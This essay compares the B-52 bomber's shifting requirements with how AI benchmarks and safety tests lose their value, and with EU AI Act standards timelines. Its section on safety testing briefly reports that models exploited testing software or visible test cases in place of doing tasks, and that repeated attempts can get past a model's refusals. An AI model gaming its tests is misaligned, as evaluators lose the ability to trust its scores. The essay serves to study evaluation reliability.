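Mandeles acknowledges how much Warden contributed. He thinks the Air Staff's objections gave Warden a reason to look for something better, and that Warden could act because AMC was fairly independent of the Air Staff. That seems plausible, but it is a narrower claim than saying that rewriting requirements is useful. The Air Force benefited from an engineer who was free to look for alternatives and from a second bomber project that produced real measurements. It could have had both without changing the December 1947 requirement, because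 that never specified a type of engine.

Brown, in *Flying Blind* (1992), is more critical of how the Air Force sets requirements. He studied all fifteen American strategic bomber programmes from the B-35, Northrop's propeller-driven flying wing of the 1940s, to the B-2 stealth bomber. He argues that strategic and bureaucratic pressures lead the armed forces to demand performance far beyond the state of the art and then to develop the weapons as fast as possible. He thinks this combination explains much of the cost, delay and disappointing performance of American weapons.

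The B-52's first requirement, written before any suitable engine existed, fits the first half of that description. The outcome fits less well, because the bomber that eventually resulted was excellent. Perhaps an overambitious requirement is much less dangerous without the hurry. The Air Force spent years finding out which of its demands were impossible, and even after it ordered production in 1951, the B-52 ranked only 63rd among its production priorities. It moved up to 27th in September 1952.

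The Air Force did take one risk of the kind Brown warns about when it approved production 15 months before the prototype flew. Its senior officers thought this was safe because the jet B-52 was no longer a radical departure from existing aircraft. Flight tests supported this view, since most of the faults pilots found were minor or fixable. Approving production in 1947 would have committed the Air Force to an engine that its manufacturer had not begun to build.

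The early changes were also cheap. In September 1947, nearly two years after the first requirement, the whole contract with Boeing came to $4.6 million. Research, development, two jet prototypes and their early testing later cost about $100 million, or about 1.5 per cent of the programme's total cost. When the Air Force gave up Model 464-29, it lost some calculations, drawings and engineers' time. By 1954 it was accepting production aircraft at more than $28 million each, which included much of the cost of the first factory tools.

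### Fewer changes once production began

The Air Force kept changing the B-52 after it chose the jet, and costs rose. In the prototypes the copilot sat behind the pilot. Early in 1951 LeMay told Boeing that this left too little room for instruments and reduced the copilot to a kind of flight engineer with emergency controls. The Air Staff agreed in August that the two should sit side by side.

For a while the plan was to build a few aircraft with the old cockpit so that production could start on time. Boeing pointed out that there would be some delay anyway, and suggested using it to give every production aircraft the new cockpit. It estimated that making the change early would save almost $17 million, more than three times the value of the entire contract in 1947. Strategic Air Command would also not have to operate and maintain two versions.

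The Air Force also changed its mind about what the aircraft was for. Strategic Air Command and the Air Staff disagreed about whether it should mainly carry bombs or gather intelligence, and whether the intelligence equipment should be mostly cameras or electronic receivers. In October 1951 the Air Staff ordered that every aircraft be a reconnaissance version, on the grounds that there was "no requirement for a B-52". In January 1955 the Air Force made bombing the first priority again.

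The reversal cost much less than it could have, largely because Boeing had suggested in 1950 that the reconnaissance equipment go in a capsule that fitted inside the bomb bay. Ground crews could replace the capsule with bomb racks, so the same airframe would serve either purpose and Boeing didn't have to predict which side would win the argument. Even so, 23 of the 50 aircraft in the B-52B series could not carry out reconnaissance at all.

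In February 1955 Strategic Air Command protested against "unnecessary changes" to the B-52 and asked for more standardisation. Its commander, LeMay, had done as much as anyone to alter the bomber, but he thought that once the Air Force had approved a nearly perfect configuration, too many immediate improvements could defeat their own purpose.

AMC and the Air Force's research and development command, by contrast, wanted to correct the bomber's faults before handing it over. Strategic Air Command preferred to accept aircraft sooner and modify them later, because it was short of modern bombers and because slight differences between aircraft would make crews harder to train and spare parts harder to stock. Strategic Air Command got its way. Engineers had proposed about 170 changes to the first 20 aircraft, and by the end of March the Air Force had cut the list to 60.

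Accepting aircraft early had drawbacks. In February 1956, after the first fatal B-52 accident, the Air Force grounded 20 aircraft because it suspected a faulty alternator, and it stopped taking deliveries until May. In July it grounded the B-52Bs again because of problems with the fuel and hydraulic systems. This disrupted training so much that in mid-1956 the second B-52 wing had no combat-ready crews. It isn't clear whether any of the 110 discarded changes would have prevented these faults. Some may have been trivial, and the engineers might have missed the alternator problem however long they waited.

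The Air Force kept improving the bomber, but it moved many of the improvements to later models or to aircraft already in service. In the summer of 1956 Boeing began installing about 150 modification kits to bring seven early B-52Bs up to the standard of the next model. Strategic Air Command had wanted a stable design that its crews could learn to fly, and it was willing to pay for some of the corrections afterwards.

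### The B-36 and two abandoned aircraft

The B-36 shows how a bomber could turn out when the Air Force largely kept to its original aim. The Army's air arm chose the design in 1941 to succeed the B-29, and wanted a range of 10,000 miles with 10,000 pounds of bombs. That same year the Douglas Aircraft Company analysed the design and concluded that it would probably fall short. Craigie, defending the B-52 in 1947, said that careful control of weight had since proved Douglas wrong, even though the B-36 had gained guns, radar and other equipment. His claim was somewhat generous, since the first model's combat radius was 3,876 miles, or about 7,750 miles out and back.

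The B-36 first flew in August 1946 and entered service in June 1948. By then the Air Force needed it to carry atomic bombs, a mission that did not exist when planners wrote the original requirement in 1941. The requirement still suited the new mission because the planners had wanted an aircraft that could carry heavy loads of conventional bombs over long distances, and range and payload also mattered most for carrying an atomic bomb.

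The B-36's speed had become outdated. Lorell and colleagues give it as 200 to 225 mph, while the F-80, an American jet fighter whose first version flew in 1944, could reach about 600 mph. In February 1949, when budget cuts threatened the B-52, its defenders in the Air Force argued that the two bombers differed mainly in timing, because the B-36 addressed the problem of strategic bombing as it had looked in 1942 and the B-52 addressed it as it looked in 1949.

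Still, the B-36 gave the Air Force an intercontinental bomber years before the B-52 was ready, which probably made it easier to keep revising the B-52 despite the delay. If the Air Force had kept revising the B-36 too, it might have entered the 1950s with no bomber that could reach the Soviet Union from North America without refuelling.

North American's experimental XB-70 bomber took the priorities of the 1950s too far. Bomber designers of that decade competed mainly on speed, altitude and range, because an aircraft that flew high and fast enough was very hard to intercept. The XB-70, which first flew in 1964, was designed to reach an altitude of 75,200 feet and a speed of 1,721 knots (about 1,980 mph), more than three times the B-52B's top speed.

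Lorell and colleagues describe how the Air Force's needs changed from the early 1960s, when fast flight at low level became the main goal. Surface-to-air missiles had made high altitude much more dangerous. The XB-70 was a remarkable design for the earlier need, but it never entered service. Its designers could hardly have converted it into a low-level bomber, since the whole aircraft depended on flying high. The older B-52 was also meant for high altitude, but the Air Force was able to adapt it to fly low.

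The XB-70 had other problems besides an outdated requirement. In the same years, development costs rose steeply, ballistic missiles took over part of the bomber's mission, and American leaders moved away from a strategy of massive nuclear retaliation. A bomber with an up-to-date requirement might also have failed. Lorell and colleagues find that no new American bomber completed development between the start of the 1960s and the mid-1970s.

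The RX-16 had the opposite problem. It was a long-range reconnaissance aircraft that the Air Force began considering soon after the Second World War, while it was rewriting the B-52's requirements. By 1949 Air Force officers still had not agreed on what equipment strategic reconnaissance needed, and they worried about the cost of building an aircraft for that purpose alone. They dropped the project and decided to modify bombers instead, so the argument over reconnaissance became an argument about the B-52.

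The same service revised the B-52 and the RX-16 in the same years, but only the B-52 project produced an aircraft. This makes it harder to credit the B-52's success to constant revision. One difference is that the B-52's officers argued about numbers but agreed on the task, which from late 1946 was an intercontinental atomic attack. The RX-16's planners could not decide what information the aircraft should collect, so no design could have satisfied them for long.

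The B-52's long career is also weaker evidence for good requirements than it looks. According to Lorell and colleagues, the Air Force originally intended the bomber to have a relatively short service life. It has lasted partly because its successors failed or arrived in small numbers. The Air Force bought only a fraction of the B-2s it had planned, at about $2 billion each. If the XB-70 had gone into service and worked, most B-52s might have been retired decades ago, and the story of their changing requirements would be less famous.

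### Why troubled programmes change their requirements

Individual examples can support almost any conclusion about changing requirements, so comparing many programmes at once would help. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American research organisation that studies air and space power, reviewed eight aircraft programmes from the early 1980s to the 2010s. Seven struggled or failed to move smoothly from the last stage of development into full production: the B-1B and B-2 bombers, the C-17 transport, the KC-46 tanker, the F-22 and F-35 fighters, and the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy.

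Nearly all of the eight programmes had trouble with cost or schedule, but in the institute's judgment only the A-12 failed to lead to a superior aircraft. This record is useful to a government deciding how much money to keep in reserve, but it can't show which habits cause the trouble. To find that out, researchers would need to study a reasonable number of programmes that went smoothly and check whether those had changed their requirements less.

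Even a larger sample could mislead, because programmes already in trouble may change their requirements more. In late 1947, for example, the Air Force lowered the speed it wanted from the B-52 to deal with an existing problem.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Of 40 weapons programmes, 20 depend on an immature technology. Those 20 overrun their budgets by 60 per cent on average and the other 20 by 10 per cent, and changing the requirements makes no difference to either group. But managers change the requirements in 15 of the programmes with an immature technology and in only 5 of the others.

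Of the 20 programmes that changed their requirements, 15 are difficult and 5 are easy, so their average overrun is 47.5 per cent. Of the 20 that did not, 5 are difficult and 15 are easy, so their average is 22.5 per cent. Changing requirements appears to more than double the overrun, but the example assumes that it has no effect, so banning changes would save nothing.

Comparing programmes could also make a helpful change look harmful. Even if dropping an impossible demand usually saves some money, programmes that did so might look worse than average, because only those in serious difficulty would have tried it. To separate the effect of the change from that of the earlier difficulties, researchers would have to compare programmes that faced similar difficulties at the same stage, and establish whether the overrun or the change came first.

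Recording why each requirement changed would also help. LeMay altered the B-52's mission in 1946 because the Air Force was planning for atomic war. The speed requirement fell in late 1947 because of a limit on what engineers could build, and Boeing studied a jet version in 1948 because of new engines. In a simple count, these would be three revisions of the same kind, but the first made the bomber heavier, the second made it feasible, and the third led towards a much better aircraft.

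A study's findings can also depend on when it starts counting changes. Analysts often measure cost growth from the start of full development, when a programme has its first serious budget. Such a study could miss most of the B-52's paper revisions, which came before the Air Force had committed to building anything, but it would include the later arguments about cockpits and reconnaissance capsules. It could find that late changes are harmful even if early changes are useful, and the B-52's history gives some support to both claims.

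Cost growth is also an incomplete measure of harm. The Air Force bought the B-1B in the 1980s to replace B-52s. One estimate put the cost of correcting its faults at $1.9 billion, an overrun of only 7 per cent, which is very good for a military aircraft. Yet some critics said that the B-1B could not do its job significantly better than the B-52s, and it was uncertain whether the extra money would bring it up to the performance originally expected.

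### Settling requirements in advance

In the 1960s the US government tried to avoid expensive changes by demanding more certainty at the start. Lofgren (2018), in *Processes of Weapons Systems Innovation*, writes that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara concluded that military technology had reached a plateau. McNamara thought the development methods of the 1950s were too risky. The armed forces had often attempted large technical leaps and begun production before development was finished, and costs had risen sharply. He wanted analysts to remove the risk before engineers started work. Funding became harder to get, and a project had to reach what Lofgren calls "perfection on paper" before contract work could begin.

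McNamara had some grounds for concern. The Air Force hurried its first long-range ballistic missiles by running several stages of development at once. This bypassed much bureaucracy but also removed some of the checks that might have caught mistakes, and the missiles suffered flight-test failures and cost overruns. More analysis beforehand could have prevented some of these.

But McNamara's rule depended on his belief that technology had reached a plateau. A requirement that takes years to perfect will still be sensible when the work begins if technology is changing slowly, but it may already be obsolete if technology is changing quickly. The B-52 would have had great difficulty meeting the rule, because Boeing won the contract with a design that fell well short of the required radius and needed an engine that nobody had built.

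Lofgren quotes the journalist Hanson Baldwin, who saw a marked drop in the development and production of new weapons between the 1950s and the first half of the 1960s. The timing fits McNamara's policy, as does the absence of any completed bomber in those years. But the money and attention going to missiles would have reduced the number of new bombers in any case. McNamara may also have prevented some bad projects, though weapons that were never built are hard to count.

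In August 2025 the US Defense Department ordered the end of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), under which a council of senior officers reviewed the armed services' requirements. The department said it did this to get new weapons to the forces faster.

A faster review should make a requirement less likely to be out of date before work on it starts. It would have helped the B-52 less, because the Air Force approved the December 1947 requirement quickly but had no design worth building until October 1948.

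## How long AI tests stay informative

AI tests go out of date because models improve, as the B-52's speed requirement did when engines and airframes improved. Developers publish enough scores for researchers to measure how quickly a test goes out of date, which depends on its purpose. A benchmark for ranking models fails when the best models all score alike, but a test for ruling out a dangerous ability can fail well before then.

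### How a benchmark loses information

A question helps to rank two models only if one of them is likely to answer it correctly and the other isn't. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) formalize this idea by placing the difficulty of a question and the ability of the best models on the same scale. A question separates the best models most sharply when its difficulty matches their ability. Much easier or much harder questions are little use, because the best models all get them right or all get them wrong. A question also loses value if developers have trained their models on it or on something very similar. The benchmark's value is the sum of its questions' values.

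For example, suppose a benchmark has 100 easy questions, 100 medium ones and 100 hard ones. In the first year the best models answer all the easy questions, about half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, for a score of around 50 per cent. Only the medium questions separate them. A year later the best models answer all the medium questions and about half of the hard ones, and score around 83 per cent. The benchmark still ranks them as well as before, because the 100 hard questions now separate them. After another year the best models answer everything, and the benchmark can no longer rank them. A benchmark can therefore keep most of its value at a score of 83 per cent, but it may have only one generation of models left.

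A benchmark stays informative longer if people keep adding hard questions. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing these questions rises ever more steeply as models improve, because few experts can write a problem that the best models can't solve and be sure of the right answer. They also argue that private firms will spend too little on this, since most of the benefit goes to others. The reasoning is plausible, but their evidence on the price of expert labour comes from micro1, a company that supplies it.

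### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured the saturation of 60 text-based benchmarks. The study drew most of its candidates from 61 reports by major AI developers and from widely cited papers, and dropped benchmarks without a reasonably current leaderboard.

Under one definition, a benchmark is saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level the benchmark allows. If the top models score alike but still do badly, the benchmark is called stagnated rather than saturated, because a new kind of model may make the scores differ again.

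Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce:

- SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- Saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, written as fractions, and n is the number of questions. SE is the standard error, roughly the gap to expect from chance alone. The index is close to 1 when the gap between s₁ and s₅ is tiny compared with SE, and close to 0 when it is large.

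If the best model solves 490 problems on a 500-problem benchmark and the fifth-best solves 480, the gap is 2 percentage points and the standard error is about 5.1 points, so R is about 0.39 and the index is about 0.86. Akhtar and colleagues class an index from 0.7 to 0.9 as high saturation and 0.9 or above as very high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

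The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. The usual formula divides by n, but they divide by its square root because some benchmarks have a few dozen questions and others have hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. With the usual formula, the index for the 500-problem example falls from 0.86 to about 0.03, which they would class as low. When they tried the usual formula on their data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 11 of the 60 stayed in the same class. Their ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated is therefore more reliable than their statement that nearly half are saturated.

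The cut-off of 0.7 is also strict. A benchmark reaches it only when the gap between the best and fifth-best models is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors, whereas statisticians usually want about two standard errors before they treat a difference as real. So some benchmarks outside the 29 probably can't separate those models either.

The index also leaves out the second half of the definition, because its ceiling is the best score so far. If five models all solved about 30 per cent of the problems, the index would be close to 1 even though most problems remained unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart in practice.

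Researchers often report scores without accounting for chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

### Why age is a poor guide

Akhtar and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant trend for older benchmarks to be more saturated, which suggests that tests do not simply expire with time. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than 60 months old. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest.

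More than two-fifths of the young benchmarks were already saturated, and nearly half of the oldest were not. So a regulator who replaced every test after, say, three years would throw away some tests that were still useful and use others that had been useless for most of that time.

Akhtar and colleagues themselves give age a larger role. When they put all the benchmark properties into one statistical model, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. They attribute the effect of age to developers continually optimising their AI models against a fixed target. This may be right, but the statistical model includes many properties and only 60 benchmarks, so it could fit the data well partly by chance. The effect of the number of questions is also partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.

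However, the sample may understate the effect of age. Benchmarks that developers had stopped reporting were less likely to be included, so the old ones that remained may be unusually durable. A better study would follow the same benchmarks from release until they no longer distinguished between models.

Some popular remedies made no measurable difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed choices. Benchmarks with secret questions were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 kept their questions secret, too few for a firm conclusion. Expert-written benchmarks looked more durable than others of similar age. Multilingual benchmarks also looked more durable, but they were on average 16 months younger than English-only ones.

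*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) shows that AI scores improve much faster in some subjects than in others. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025 and counted a benchmark as saturated once the best score passed 90 per cent. The best scores on every major benchmark rose between 2020 and 2025, but they passed 90 per cent at different times. On average, scores rose by 9 percentage points a year on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 34 points a year on MATH, a set of competition problems. At those rates, going from 10 to 90 per cent would take almost nine years on MMLU and less than two and a half years on MATH.

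These rates are rough, since Krakauer had scores for only 42 per cent of possible model-benchmark pairs. He also fitted curves to the best scores to estimate where they would level off, and got 94 per cent for MMLU and 92 per cent for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But for HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the estimate was 104 per cent, which is impossible. Curves fitted to so few points are a poor way to predict when a test will stop being useful.

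His data also suggest that replacing a saturated benchmark has become harder. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, a single underlying factor explained 92 per cent of the variation in scores on five benchmarks. A model that did well on one usually did well on the others, so any of the five could replace another. Among models released in the following six months, the figure fell to 77 per cent. Each group contained only seven models, so the fall is weak evidence at best, but it fits Krakauer's view that developers had begun to specialise.

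### How fast the best models improve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. A model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

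GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks by how long they take people, and models usually finish them several times faster.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. The pace has since increased, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year, citing the technology publication The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

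Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would probably be about 24 hours at the end of the year. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about the length of a working week.

METR has struggled to keep its tasks hard enough for improving models. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model succeeds at almost everything, the 50 per cent point lies beyond the longest tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the estimate a lot.

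Most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, but this kept it informative for a few months at most. Even the new version had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and in its February progress report METR (2026) described it as "now nearly saturated". METR's best estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

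METR published another update on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The test can now measure more capable models, but the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. In the full title of METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

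The rate of progress is more certain than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour time horizon could be anything from about 17 to 92 hours. A rule that took effect at a particular time horizon could therefore apply much too early or too late, even if everyone agreed on the trend.

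Multiplying task length by a given factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily each time task length doubled. This makes some of the early progress less impressive but gives little reason to discount the recent doublings.

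### Ranking models and ruling out dangers

People who test for a dangerous ability want to know whether any model has it, and may not care which model is best. A test that is useless for ranking models can therefore still be excellent for safety. Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks, all easier than a real attack. The table applies Akhtar and colleagues' formula to three possible results.

| Best and fifth-best scores | Saturation index | Value for ranking | Value for ruling out the ability |
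|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 0% | 1 | None | High |
| 70% and 20% | About 0.001 | High | Low for the best model |
| 98% and 98% | 1 | None | None |

The first and last rows have the same index, although the first result is the most reassuring and the last is not reassuring at all. In the middle row, the benchmark ranks models very well, but testers can no longer use it to show that the best model is harmless. Safety tests may therefore stop being useful earlier than saturation studies suggest.

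A pass also becomes less alarming over time. Suppose a model capable of a real attack would pass the test 99 per cent of the time, and a model incapable of one would at first pass only 5 per cent. A pass is then about 20 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, so it is a serious warning. A failure is 95 times as likely from a harmless model, so it is strong reassurance.

Now suppose models get better at the test's simplified tasks, so that even those incapable of a real attack pass 90 per cent of the time. A dangerous model is then only 1.1 times as likely to pass as one of these, so testers learn almost nothing from a pass. A failure would still be reassuring, but the best models rarely fail any more.

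Models can also pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Ulurmak and Kurban cite METR's reports of models exploiting the testing software or the visible test cases instead of doing the task. METR's reviewers look for this and rescore the attempts they catch, which is one reason a single evaluation usually takes at least a week or two.

METR's work on AI research shows what testers can do once models have passed the easier tests. If AI could do most of the work of developing better AI, progress might accelerate sharply. Models' short time horizons used to be a good reason to doubt that they could do this. A time horizon of a week is much less reassuring, but it doesn't show that a model can run a research programme.

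One response is to test abilities that are harder to score. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. These results are some evidence that AI can't yet take over research entirely, because choosing what to investigate needs similar judgment. But tasks like these need expert judges, who may disagree and are slower than the automatic checks that work for most programming tasks.

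METR also examined unpublished evidence from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research.

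An assessment like this comes closer to the real concern than any set of practice tasks, but outsiders can't repeat it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A company whose safety policy relied on a test score would have to rely on expert judgment instead, and the public would have to accept much of that judgment without being able to check it.

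A high score is reassuring on tests of safe behaviour, such as those that count how often a model refuses to help with a crime. Like other minimum safety standards, these tests can go out of date while models keep passing them.

The number of attempts also matters. If a model refuses 97 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 95 per cent chance of getting help at least once. Ulurmak and Kurban found no common procedure that companies applied across the leading models. Companies allow different numbers of attempts and use different judges, so their published refusal rates are hard to compare.

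### Unreliability behind a nearly perfect score

A nearly saturated test can still be informative if researchers score it differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, has 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants.

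The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a success only if a model was right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants. On this measure the same five models scored between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent, averaging 85.8. The least consistent of the 18 models succeeded at least once on nearly every group of questions but was consistently right on fewer than a fifth of those groups.

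For the best models, much of the drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. The lower figure gives a better idea of how the model performs when someone relies on it repeatedly, but it doesn't reveal a separate weakness. An automated process that failed 14 per cent of the time would be unacceptable for many purposes, even if each step looked nearly perfect.

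The stricter scoring also makes the benchmark better at ranking models. With single tries, the formula of Akhtar and colleagues gives an index of about 0.85 for the top five, which they would class as high saturation. With the consistency scores and 136 groups, the index is about 0.48, or moderate. The questions are the same in both cases, so saturation depends on the scoring rule as well as on their difficulty. Changing the rule may take less work than writing a harder test.

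Neither figure is a general failure rate for easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. Mistakes may therefore be less common than the average suggests in text-only work, and more common when a model inspects photographs.

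### From leaderboards to real use

METR makes its tasks self-contained and precisely specified so that they are fair to both people and machines. Most jobs involve messier problems and knowledge of earlier decisions, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer, rather than an experienced colleague, could do in two hours. METR's researchers found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when they judged its work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

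The gap may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark projections with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam estimated the projections by converting scores on a broader index into METR's time horizons, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. However, METR's findings on messier work also suggest a gap.

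A model's time horizon is also a poor guide to which tasks it will fail. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer can't tell from the single figure on METR's chart whether GPT-5 could do its tasks reliably or not at all.

Benchmarks can also underestimate what a deployed system can do. Krakauer points out that developers designed many of them for models working without tools, but people now use models that can search the web and run programs. He compares this to measuring a literate person's intelligence without letting them write anything down. In a safety test, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a model that fails at a task without tools may succeed with them.

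In mid-2026 METR had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, all recent models from leading companies. METR has limited capacity and publishes time horizons only for models that are already public. It warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

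## Standards and thresholds written into AI law

A company can replace an outdated AI test within weeks, but a legislature usually needs years to change a requirement or number it has written into law. Legislatures also often depend on other bodies for technical detail. Missing technical detail delayed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, while the compute thresholds in European and American law are fixed numbers.

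### From request to harmonised standard

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed the text substantially before it entered into force. The standards for high-risk systems had a separate timetable.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, due by April 2025 |
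| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission replaces its request and sets a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes tying the high-risk duties to the readiness of standards |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first standard, EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force and sets fixed dates instead |
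| 19 October 2026 | The Commission announces the citation of EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting*, national members comment on a draft standard in a stage called the enquiry, and a formal vote follows before the standard goes to the Commission for its final check. JTC 21, the joint committee that drafts the AI standards, has members from more than 20 countries, including companies, researchers, consumer groups and charities, according to its slides for national officials, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The Commission's AI Office attends the working groups and checks whether the drafts meet the request.

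The Commission made its first request more than a year before the Act had a final text, so it worked from its own 2021 proposal and later had to rewrite the request to match the law as passed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) also notes that CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" in September 2024. The ten subjects the standards had to cover stayed the same, so the rewriting probably wasted little work. But the standards' drafters, like Boeing's engineers in 1947, spent two years working to a requirement that was still changing.

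The new deadline was only ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC had already announced in the spring that the work would extend into 2026 (Euronews, 2025), so the Commission can hardly have expected them to finish by August 2025. They missed the deadline, as they had missed the first one. JTC 21's slides from that September give the new deadline as August 2026, which contradicts the Commission's decision, the better authority on the date. However, the slides correctly projected that the first standards would come in the second half of 2026.

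JTC 21 blamed its delays on the technical difficulty of the work, the need for consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. The AI standards newsletter adamleonsmith adds that the Commission requested standards in some areas that had no established good practice. The Air Staff had the same difficulty in 1945, when it asked for a bomber that needed an engine nobody had built. A larger committee or a stricter deadline would not have helped much with the lack of established practice.

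However, European standards for mature technologies can also be very late. The same newsletter reports that revising the main European cement standard has taken more than a decade. Cement has changed far more slowly than AI, so the procedure itself must account for some of the delay.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the formal vote on an AI standard if the enquiry was positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), JTC 21 would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. Strategic Air Command made a similar choice when it accepted B-52s early and corrected some of their faults later. Companies get a standard sooner but may have to adapt to a revised one soon afterwards.

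Faster drafting can also make it harder for outsiders to follow the committee's decisions. In late November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how the standards bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Movable dates and fixed dates

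Under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, the start of the high-risk duties would have depended on when standards were available. Niestadt explains that after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, companies would have had six months to comply for the listed sensitive uses and twelve months for AI in regulated products. Without this confirmation, the duties would still have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

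The main argument for delay was cost. In *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, legislators say that missing standards and guidance, together with late preparations by national authorities, threatened to raise compliance costs significantly. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, a range wide enough to suggest that it could not be very sure of the saving. It did no separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical.

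Radio equipment provides more concrete evidence for the case. Until 2025 manufacturers had no harmonised standards for some of their cybersecurity duties, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by an outside body. With a standard, they could have assessed their own products. A similar gap would probably have hurt small AI companies most, and SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the AI duties to wait for both standards and official guidance.
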